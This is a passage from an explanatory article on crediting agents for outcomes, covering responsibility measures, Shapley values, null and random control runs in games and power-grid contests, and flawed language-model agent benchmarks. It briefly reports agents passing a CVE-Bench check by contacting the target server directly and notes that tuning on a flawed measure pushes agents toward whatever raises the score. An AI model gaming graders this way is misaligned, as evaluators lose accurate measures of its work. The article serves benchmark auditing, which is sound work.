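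The agent that restarts the server ahead of the backup has degree 1 if the analyst may hold the backup at "did not run". The backup did not in fact run, so this requires no change. But the analyst is then assuming that a reliable backup would fail to run while the server was still down. Chockler and Halpern allow the analyst to rule out such unreasonable contingencies. An analyst who does so must cancel the backup instead, which counts as one change and lowers the agent's degree to 1/2. The backup's degree is 0 either way.

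Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew before it acted. Suppose an agent about to send a restart command thinks four situations are equally likely: the server is already up, another agent is sending the same command, a backup is due in five minutes, or there is no backup. Its degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so its degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If the analyst rules out the situation with no backup, the average is 1/2. The same calculation applies to praise, and it distinguishes an agent that acted on good information from one that was lucky.

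*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that degrees of responsibility match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. But the degree loses information because it depends only on the fewest other changes needed to make an agent decisive. Suppose one agent can restart a server alone, two others can restart it only by working together, and all three act at once. The restart fails only if the first agent and at least one of the others don't act. Each agent therefore becomes decisive after one other change, so all three have degree 1/2, even though the first agent could have restarted the server alone. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) makes this criticism using an example with the same structure.

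### Agents that act in turn

Agents usually act many times, and each action depends on what the agent has seen so far. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to several agents acting over a series of steps with partial information. It describes each agent's policy and the environment by rules plus fixed random inputs, so that an analyst can change one action and replay the rest of the run.

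In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and takes the first. If the assassin had held back, the same policy would have led to poisoning at the second chance. The analyst must therefore change two actions to save the victim, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1. An agent can thus halve its responsibility for harm by adopting a policy of repeating the harmful act until it succeeds. Persistent agents also lose credit for good outcomes. An agent that restarts a server, and would have done so later if it hadn't the first time, gets half as much credit as one that wouldn't have tried again. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives both assassins degree 1.

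Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to holding one agent's action fixed when that agent was reacting to another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the 2015 version counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected. Their definition avoids this conclusion. It also counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run as in the real one.

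These refinements often change the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested them on a card game between two teams of two, looking for the actions that kept one team from winning. They ran 50 games at each of five lengths. In at least half of the six-round games, where the team takes 12 actions, the 2015 version wrongly included two or more of those actions in a cause, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 different sets of minimal changes that would have won the game. Most of the responsibility moved from one teammate to the other as the scoring method used more of this information.

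Those results come from a game whose rules and policies the analysts knew. Exact calculation is intractable in larger problems, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a search method in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. They also found that even unlimited computing may not yield a good approximation when the record of a run contains too little information about its random inputs.

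### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

Researchers who train teams of agents need a number for each agent, and the team usually receives only one. A difference reward is the team's result minus the result with one agent's action replaced by a default:

$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $a$ is what all the agents did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone except agent $i$ did, and $c_i$ is the default action. If the default is to do nothing, each of the two agents that restarted the server gets 1 − 1 = 0, as under the but-for test.

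The zero is useful for training. The second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change in that action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's result by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) adds that the subtraction removes some of the noise from the other agents' activity. For the two agents, a zero correctly shows that either could have done something else. If both stopped sending restart commands, either one would score 1 by starting again.

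Choosing a default raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes one alternative, the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average result of the agent's own policy. Under this measure, a lone agent that restarts a crashed server 80% of the time gets a credit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it does so, because its average result is already 0.8. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions. Both methods compare an action with the agent's usual behavior, so they can't measure what the team would lose without the agent.

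The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole result among the members. Imagine that they join the team one at a time in random order. Each member's share is the average amount by which the result improves when that member joins. If $v(C)$ is the result that a group $C$ would achieve without the others, and $n$ is the number of members in the full team $N$, the share of member $i$ is

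$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

For the two agents, $v$ is 0 for the empty group and 1 for every other group. The first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each agent joins first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. When one agent can restart the server alone and two others can do so only together, the capable agent makes the difference unless it joins last, so its share is 2/3. Each of the others makes the difference in one of the six orders and gets 1/6.

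Shapley shares always add up to the full group's result minus what the empty group achieves. Interchangeable members get equal shares, and a member who never changes the result gets nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which three language-model agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent doesn't change the result, so scoring each agent by the effect of its removal gives all three zero. The Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 points. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of duplicate solutions under its own measure of value.

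To calculate these shares, an analyst needs the result for every possible group of agents. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, not counting the empty one. Jiang and colleagues point out that rerunning a team of language models without one member can also change what the others write. An analyst who has only the log of one run must estimate what the smaller groups would have done.

The Shapley value also doesn't depend on the order of events. If the company counts the backup as a member of the team, the agent and the backup each get 1/2, although the backup never ran. If the company counts the backup as part of the environment, the empty group achieves the full result by 2:10, so the agent's share is zero.

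### How likely it is that the agent was needed

All of these calculations assume that the analyst knows what each alternative would have produced. With the 100 faults from the first example, the company knows only that 75% clear with the agent and 60% clear without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that a success would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the agent and $p_0$ the rate without it, and the faults went to the agent as if at random, then

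$$\frac{\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

For the 100 faults, the limits are 20% and about 53%, which matches the earlier range of 15 to 40 fixed faults among the 75 that cleared. If the company knows that the agent never prevents a fault from clearing, the answer is exactly 20%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can tighten the limits.

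Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the rate of harm, because the lower limit then exceeds 50%. An agent working on these faults can't meet that standard because it can't double a 60% success rate. Even if it cleared all 100 faults, it would have been needed for exactly 40% of them.

The limits also depend on how the agent got its cases. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it. On the usual calculation, the drug was needed for only 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug. Those who decline it and die make up 1.4% of all patients, the same share that would die if nobody took the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability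 of necessity for those who died is 100%. An agent's record could mislead in the same way if engineers decide which faults it gets, and combining that record with a randomised trial could reveal the problem.

An agent can be useful even when it wasn't necessary. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the chance that the agent would have succeeded in a case that failed without it. For the 100 faults, it lies between 15/40 and 40/40, or 37.5% and 100%. Neither of the two agents that restarted the server together was necessary, but either would have been sufficient on a server with no other help.

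### Matching the measure to the decision

The measures give different answers for the two crashes, taking the server's being up at 2:10 as the outcome:

| Measure | Two agents act at once | Agent acts before the backup |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither is a cause | neither is a cause |
| Difference reward (default: do nothing) | 0 each | agent 0, backup 0 |
| Actual cause (2015 version) | each is part of a cause | agent is a cause, backup is not |
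| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | agent 1 or 1/2, backup 0 |
| Shapley value (both as members) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

A manager deciding whether to cancel one of the two agents should use the but-for test or the difference reward. Experiments that remove a teammate measure the same thing. The correct forecast is zero loss, provided the other agent stays. The manager can't add the two zeros to justify canceling both, because estimating the loss from removing a group requires comparing outcomes with and without the whole group.

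To find out which component restarted the server, an investigator needs the definition of actual cause, the only approach in the table that reliably separates the agent from the idle backup. Degrees of responsibility then show how much the result depended on each component. Chockler and Halpern suggest using these degrees to check for redundancy. If each of three components has degree 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

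A company splitting a 10-dollar fee needs shares that add up to 10 dollars. The Shapley value pays the two agents 5 dollars each. Difference rewards would pay them nothing, even though the server is running. Payments based on degrees of responsibility would come to 15 dollars for the three agents in the earlier example. But a vendor can also manipulate the Shapley value by running two copies of its agent. There are then three interchangeable agents, and that vendor collects two thirds of the fee without having improved anything. To prevent this, the company would have to count vendors instead of copies.

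*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit as Shapley-based, but it measures each agent's effect by how much performance changes when that agent is masked, which is in effect a difference reward. When two agents are redundant, this calculation gives each of them zero, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

The score for the same restart can be 0, 1/2 or 1, which a sceptic could take to mean that "contribution" isn't a definite quantity and that an evaluator can simply report the most flattering number. The usual reply is that the measures answer different questions. Removing an agent may not change the outcome, even though the agent has earned half the credit. Baier, Funke and Majumdar similarly note that degrees of responsibility are meant for comparing one situation with another, while their Shapley-based value compares the participants within one situation.

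Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, found a practical difference of this kind. They had teams of three language-model specialists diagnose rare diseases, and used credit scores to choose which of the specialists' remarks to save as examples for later cases. Difference rewards were better at picking out the decisive turns, while Shapley-style scores spread the credit more widely and favoured remarks that built consensus. Difference rewards are therefore the better choice for a team that wants examples of decisive reasoning, even though they would be a poor way to divide a fee.

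The reply is convincing if the evaluator states the question before seeing the scores, but it doesn't resolve disagreements over a single question, such as whether the agent that beat the backup has degree 1 or 1/2. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and proposes judging definitions by whether they're useful.

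## Control runs in games and simulators

In a game or a simulator, an evaluator can find out what would have happened without the agent by replaying the same episode with another policy in its place. Researchers call this a control run.

### How to run a control

The evaluator first fixes a list of starting states and the random seeds from which the software generates chance events. The agent plays through the list, and then a control, either a null policy or a random policy, plays through the same list. The control has the same permitted actions and time limit as the agent, and the same code scores both. Researchers who simulate power grids use recorded series of electricity generation and demand. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) explains that these series let researchers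 test different agents under the same conditions.

Matching episodes one by one makes the comparison more precise. In the example of the 100 faults, comparing two separate groups left the net effect anywhere between about 2 and 28 points. Suppose a simulator instead replays the same faults under both policies. If $f$ faults clear only with the agent and $h$ clear only without it, the standard error of the net effect over $n$ faults is

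$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{f+h}{n} - \left(\frac{f-h}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The 95% interval would be about 8 to 22 points for an agent that fixed 15 faults and harmed none, and about 4 to 26 points for one that fixed 25 and harmed 10. The replay also shows which of the two happened.

Pairing can fail if all chance events in the simulator draw on one stream of random numbers, because one extra action by the agent may shift every later draw. Giving each source of chance its own stream prevents this.

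The number of runs needed depends on the control. A null policy in an environment without chance events gives the same result every time, so one run per starting state is enough. A random policy needs many runs. If it fails in all $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about $3/n$. Showing by simulation alone that random play wins less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a win. Agents that learn also need repeated training runs, because different seeds can produce policies of very different quality.

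### Doing nothing on a power grid

Power grids suit a null control because supply and demand keep changing whether or not anyone acts. In the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019, an agent must keep a simulated grid running. A line that carries too much current for too long disconnects, its current moves to other lines, and a chain of such failures can cause a blackout. The agent's cheapest option is to change the grid's topology, meaning which lines are in service and how equipment connects at each substation.

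*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring of a contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. An immediate blackout scores −100, the do-nothing policy scores 0, and reaching the end of a scenario scores 80. A further 20 points were available for also cutting operating costs, but no team earned them. The winning team averaged 59.26 on one track and 51.06 on the other over 24 week-long scenarios. Because the do-nothing policy scores 0, these scores already exclude what the grid would have managed by itself.

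Setting zero at the do-nothing policy's score causes problems. The organisers found it sometimes too harsh, with agents losing up to 20 points over a few time steps. If an idle grid blacks out after ten steps, the whole range from −100 to 0 is spread over only ten steps. Zero also represents different levels of performance in different contests. According to *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), the NeurIPS contest included an opponent that attacks the grid, while another contest that year did not. The do-nothing policy scores 0 in both, even though an idle grid fails much sooner under attack.

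### Why idleness is often right

Engineers design grids to work without constant adjustment. In the normal topology, every line is in service and current has several routes to follow. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that when nobody acted in the scenarios for the first contest, overloads appeared only 3% of the time. An unnecessary change can push current onto a line that wasn't overloaded, and equipment that has just switched can't switch again for several steps. The organisers therefore included one scenario with no overloads, to catch agents that react at random, and others in which overloads disappear by themselves, to catch agents that overreact. They judged doing nothing to be much better than acting at random.

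A rescoring after the contest compared two of the entries on spare line capacity alone, ignoring blackouts. Doing nothing scored 0, and a planner given full information about the future scored 100. On one of the ten scenarios, an expert system that adjusted the grid constantly scored −10.5, worse than doing nothing. The other entry, which was trained by reinforcement learning and acted only when a line was nearing its limit, scored 90.2 on the same scenario.

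Most later teams wrote this restraint into their agents as a fixed rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveyed the published agents and found that, on average, the learned policy takes over only when the most heavily loaded line passes about 93% of its capacity. Below that, the rule keeps the agent idle. Both the rule and the learned policy affect the final score, and a comparison with inaction can't separate their effects.

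### Sixty per cent, or zero

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, measured how often a simulated grid of 14 substations gets through a day without a blackout when the agent does nothing. The simulator restored the normal topology before each day began. With every line available, the do-nothing policy completed 59.80% of days. When random outages disabled a line for four hours twice a day, it completed 46.57%.

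Van der Sar and colleagues used a newer version of the same grid but let each episode run for about 8,000 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The do-nothing policy completed none of these episodes, although it lasted nearly six days on average. The longer test could produce such a drop even on an identical grid. A policy with an independent 60% chance of surviving each day would survive 28 days in a row less than once in a million attempts. A do-nothing baseline can therefore be interpreted only alongside the length of the test.

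Both groups also ran a greedy rule as a second control. When a line nears its limit, the rule simulates every permitted action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the highest load on any line.

| Test | Do nothing | Greedy rule | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single days, all lines available (de Jong and colleagues) | 59.8% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Single days, random outages (de Jong and colleagues) | 46.6% | 81.8% | 86.3% |
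| Four-week episodes, no attacks (van der Sar and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Four-week episodes, lines under attack (van der Sar and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of days or episodes completed. The learned agents did much better than inaction but worse than simple programs. On single days with all lines available, de Jong's neural network achieved 91% of the possible gain over doing nothing, while the greedy rule achieved 99% without training. In the four-week episodes, an evaluator who had run only the null control would have credited reinforcement learning with a gain of 78.6 points, without learning that a short program gains 100 points.

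The network beat the greedy rule when outages were random, but a more cautious rule did better still, completing 92.4% of those days. The cautious rule looks for a topology that could also survive the loss of another line, and falls back on the greedy rule during an outage. When lines were under attack for four weeks, no policy finished an episode, so the policies can be compared only by the share of steps they survived. Doing nothing survived 1.9% of steps, the greedy rule 9.0%, and an agent trained against attacks 5.7%.

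The learned agents' advantage is speed. In van der Sar's tests, the trained agent avoided fewer blackouts than the greedy rule, but it took about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 370 for the rule. The difference in speed matters more on large grids, where the rule has far more actions to simulate.

The 2020 contest had a similar result. A simple expert system that tried 200 preselected actions in simulation came second on one of the two tracks. It scored 49.32, less than two points behind the winner. Marot and colleagues concluded that this "sets bounds on the added value of Machine Learning" for the problem.

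### Random play and the Atari scale

In video games, doing nothing usually loses quickly, so researchers have mostly used random play as the control. The best-known convention comes from Mnih and colleagues (2015), who trained a neural network to play 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They scored it on each game as

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

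where "human" is the score of a professional games tester. A result of 100% means level with the tester, and the zero is random play, which isn't a neutral starting point, as Marklund and colleagues argue.

In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 points and the human tester scored 17,298. Without subtracting the random-play score, a program with 16,000 points would seem to have nearly human skill even though it had learned nothing.

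Dividing by such a small gap also makes the result very sensitive to the tester's score. The network scored 42,684 at Video Pinball, or 2,539% of human performance. If the tester had scored 1,000 points more, about 6%, that percentage would have fallen to 1,295%. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and the network 401.2, or 1,327%. A 6% change in the tester's score there would have moved the percentage by less than 100 points. A few games with small gaps can dominate an average over all 49, which is why many later papers reported the median across games instead.

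### Winning without looking

Random play can also be too weak a control. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark, each unit in a small army has its own policy and sees only part of the battlefield. Success was supposed to require units to react to what they saw and coordinate.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) describes training open-loop policies that received only the current time step and the unit's identity, with no information about where the enemy was or which units were still alive. These policies still won a good share of their battles on many maps. Each map began with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of moves was often enough. Random play would not have exposed this weakness, because a random policy does not learn a sequence that works.

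The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, varies unit types and starting positions between battles and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. A fixed sequence of actions that works in one battle now fails in another. The open-loop control had shown that the old maps didn't test whether agents could respond to what they observed, so the new maps could be designed to test it.

### ARC-AGI-3: screening out luck

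The ARC Prize Foundation made random play part of the design of the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Nothing changes between turns, so a null policy always scores zero.

To exclude lucky wins, the designers ran random agents on each game, first for up to 50,000 steps and then for 1,000,000. They rejected any level after the first that a random agent beat in the longer test. They also mapped the states a player could reach, merging move sequences that led to the same state, and used the map to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins. They accepted a level if that chance was at most 1 in 10,000, though first levels could be easier because they serve as tutorials. In one game, random play has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level, but the first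 level of a five-level game carries only a fifteenth of the weight.

Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring makes trial and error expensive. To save money, the foundation stops official runs at five times the human number of actions, so an agent that would have scored below 4% on a level gets nothing for it.

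Squaring also magnifies any error in the baseline, which was originally the second-best human player's result on each level. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize criticised its own rule for counting luck as reasoning. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. ARC Prize also found that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because each level's score was capped at 100% and the better levels could not make up for the bad one.

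The revised rule compares the agent with the median player instead of the second-best and raises the cap for a level to 115%. If the second-best person needs 10 actions, the median person 20, and an agent 40, the agent's score rises from 6.25% to 25% without any change in its play. The foundation put the net effect of both changes across the whole benchmark at about half a percentage point.

The median here includes only people who finished the level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. All ten people who tried one of the public games solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another, so the baseline for the last level of the harder game reflects two unusually successful players rather than a typical person.

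Screening against random play doesn't rule out methodical search. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both relied on exploring as many actions as possible and stumbling on a win. Their scores are far above chance but are weak evidence that a program has understood a game.

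When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT 5.4 at 0.20% and Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. These models played different games from the preview programs and had no scaffold designed for the task. The launch scores no longer reflect what agents can do. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) notes that agents that write their own working models of the games in code have since solved much of the challenge.

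The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from people. Like the StarCraft timetables, it wins without using any information from the game as it plays. The official leaderboard excludes results on the public games, partly because agent designers can study those games in advance.

### A random walk through a maze

Potapov's own benchmark, AGI Maze, places an agent in a grid it can't see. The agent has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit, and learns about walls only by bumping into them. Rivers and pits move it elsewhere. The control is a random walk, which picks one of four directions at each step.

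On mazes of 5 by 4 squares, with a limit of 200 steps, the random walk succeeded 3.2% of the time. Of four small language models that made 100 attempts each, GPT-5 Mini succeeded 3 times, Gemini 3.1 Flash Light once, and GPT-4o Mini and MiniMax M2.7 never. Potapov reports that none of the models beat the random walk on mazes of this size or larger. The results don't show that the models were worse than chance, because a walker with a 3.2% success rate would fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 4% of the time.

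The differences are clearer in the smaller mazes. On one set of 3-by-3 mazes, the random walk succeeded 24.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash Light 79% and GPT-4o Mini 11%. GPT-4o Mini did worse than the random walk on every set. A model can do worse than chance if it keeps making the same mistake, such as repeatedly walking into a wall it has already found, because a random walk eventually tries something else.

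Stronger models did much better on the 5-by-4 mazes. In a few runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%, and these rates rose to 60% and 70% when the models wrote notes to themselves before each move. That is around twenty times the random rate. A random walk uses no memory, so beating it shows only that an agent makes some use of what it has seen. A short program that records its position and heads for the nearest unexplored square would be a harder control to beat. The rivers and pits would sometimes cause it to make errors, and the models' lead over it would show how well they handle the uncertainty these obstacles create.

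### A random participant in psychology experiments

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, as human volunteers do. The composite score runs from 0 to 100 and combines finishing the experiment, performing accurately and showing the patterns of behaviour typical of people. The control presses a random valid key on every trial. It ran ten times on each experiment, and the same code scored it and the models.

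The random agent averaged a composite of 31.31. It finished every session, which no model did, and finishing alone accounts for about 16.6 of its points. Anyone who assumed that an agent without ability would score near zero would have misread every other result:

| Agent | Composite, all sessions | Difference from random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | +27.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | +12.9 |
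| GPT-5.4 Nano | 36.1 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | −4.9 |

Qwen scored below the random agent mostly because it abandoned sessions. It averaged 48.3 across the 41 of its 100 sessions that had enough data to measure behaviour. An agent that stops early can get the same composite score as one that plays badly, so Fernandez and colleagues report the three components separately.

The random agent also helped improve the scoring. An early version gave credit in a repeated game for cooperating at least some of the time, which a player pressing random keys will almost always do. The researchers replaced that test with a check for whether the agent usually cooperates after its opponent has cooperated.

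The control runs didn't match the models' runs exactly. The random agent received only the text of each page, while the models also received screenshots. The missing screenshots don't affect the random agent's score, because it ignores its input. In one experiment, the random agent also made only 80 attempts, while the models could make up to 200, so its score there is a less reliable baseline.

In an experiment on foraging, all four models scored below the random agent. Participants collect rewards from a patch that gradually runs out, and must decide when to accept a penalty for moving to a new one. The models chose to stay 96% of the time. Random key presses made the agent leave more often, which happened to be closer to the best strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, scored 77.7 in its single session, against the random agent's 32.6. Part of that lead could come from simply leaving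 more often than the other models did. Measuring how much would require a control that leaves every patch after a fixed number of harvests.

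## What an agent that does nothing scores on language-model benchmarks

As a control, evaluators of language-model agents can use a program that returns an empty answer and calls no tools, which is even simpler than random play in games. Most benchmark tasks require a change, such as a new booking or repaired code, so this null policy should score close to zero. But it scores well above zero on some widely used benchmarks, and on one it has outscored a real agent.

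### Silence as a correct answer

τ-bench, the customer-service test, gives an agent a company's rules, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer whose lines another language model writes. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with a target. For some tasks it also checks whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the target state is the same as the starting state. An agent that never answers the customer passes too, because it also leaves the database unchanged and the task requires no particular text.

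The empty agent tested by Zhu and colleagues passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%. The empty agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks.

The null policy looks even better on τ-bench's stricter measure, which counts how often an agent passes the same task several times in a row. The policy does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% however many times each task is repeated. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task would pass four times in a row only 24% of the time.

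Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, recounted the retail tasks and found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 (4.3%). The difference from 6% is about two tasks and could come from different versions of the task list. They also replayed recorded conversations through the grader. A successful conversation scored 1, but it scored 0 after they corrupted one of its changes to the database. Another conversation scored 0 after they replaced its required answer with a wrong one. The grader is therefore good at detecting wrong work, and a developer who tested it only on good and bad attempts would not have noticed that it also passes some runs in which the agent does nothing.

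Subtracting the null policy's 38% from every agent's score would not fix the problem. Suppose an agent passes 12 of the 31 airline tasks that need some action and 6 of the 19 that don't. Its total is 18 out of 50, or 36%, two points below the null policy, even though the null policy passes none of the 31 tasks that need action. A company would need the two scores separately to see that the agent can do part of the job but too often acts when it shouldn't.

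### What a repaired version changed

Later work found other faults in the airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50. It drops tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, or dates in the past that make the request impossible. The 13 agents on its leaderboard score between 32.1% and 83.1% on the remaining tasks.

The leaderboard has no entry for an agent that does nothing. If the grading rule is the same, such an agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73%, because the 26 tasks could include none of the 19 that it passes, or all of them. At 73%, it would outscore nine of the 13 agents. Running an empty program once would show its actual score.

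Correcting an answer key can even raise the null policy's score. Some of the discarded keys required the agent to cancel flights that the company's rules forbid it to cancel. If the developers had corrected such a key instead of dropping the task, the right outcome would have been an unchanged database, which the null policy also produces.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues found the τ-bench result during a wider audit. They started with benchmarks that leading AI companies had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, along with prize-winning benchmarks from academic conferences. From these they chose ten that were open source and covered a range of abilities, from fixing software to using websites. They scored each benchmark against their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, giving 1 point for each item it satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the effect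 of the flaws they found.

The checklist separates two conditions. Task validity means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

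KernelBench, in which agents try to write fast programs for graphics chips, failed on outcome validity because its tests varied the numbers fed to each program but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

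Zhu and colleagues describe the τ-bench problem as a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without being able to read the ticket rules. But in their item-by-item scoring, they deduct the points under outcome validity, because the answer key is empty. Both classifications fit, so a developer could fix the problem in the tasks, by making success depend on reading the rules, or in the grader, by requiring evidence that the agent read them.

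A do-nothing agent also passed 4.4% of the tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites. Some WebArena questions have no answer, and the language model that grades replies accepted an empty reply as correct. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA got the checklist's point for publishing a trivial agent's result, and that agent was a search engine rather than one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the grader had counted signs of an attempt in a log as success, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Another check was meant to test whether the agent had made the application contact a particular server. Agents passed it suspiciously often in trial runs because they could contact the server themselves, without going through the application. Closing that route lowered success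 rates by 10%. Together, the corrections reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

### The empty database migration

Engineers can make the same mistake when they invent measures for their own systems. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translates database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty migration, with no translated code in it, outscored their agent on every headline measure they had published until then.

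One of those measures was how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function definition without checking that the tables and other functions it mentions exist, so about 78% of the acceptances were not evidence that the translation worked. Another measure compared the translated program's output with the original's. Two empty outputs count as identical and score a perfect 1.0. Of the first 20 original programs, 11 printed nothing, so an empty migration would average at least 0.55 across those 20.

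Better translation could also lower the score. When the engineers taught the agent to reproduce one of Oracle's rules, two translations that had been silently returning blanks began to raise the same error as the original. This was correct, but the number of accepted programs fell.

Grynets and colleagues now require every headline measure to pass a test. If $f$ is the measure, $a_\varnothing$ the null agent and $a_{\text{ref}}$ a reference agent, then

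$$f(a_\varnothing) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The reference agent must beat the null agent by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the engineers may not report the measure as a headline result or use it to tune the agent automatically, since tuning would push the agent towards whatever raises the score. They also publish the numerator and denominator of every average. Under a stricter check against a real Oracle database, they could show that 108 of 216 translated units were correct.

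The rule is easy to satisfy. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader fails if the reference is the GPT-4o agent, which scores 35%, but can pass with any reference agent that scores above 38%. So the benchmark could become admissible because agents improved, even though an agent that does nothing would still pass the same 19 tasks.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is worthless, which is true of an empty migration but not always on a power grid. One expert system that constantly adjusted a grid scored below inaction because its adjustments did harm. Using a known correct solution as the reference avoids mistaking a bad agent like this for a bad measure. If an empty answer scores as well as a correct solution on a task that needs some action, the task or the grader must be at fault.

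### Tests before release

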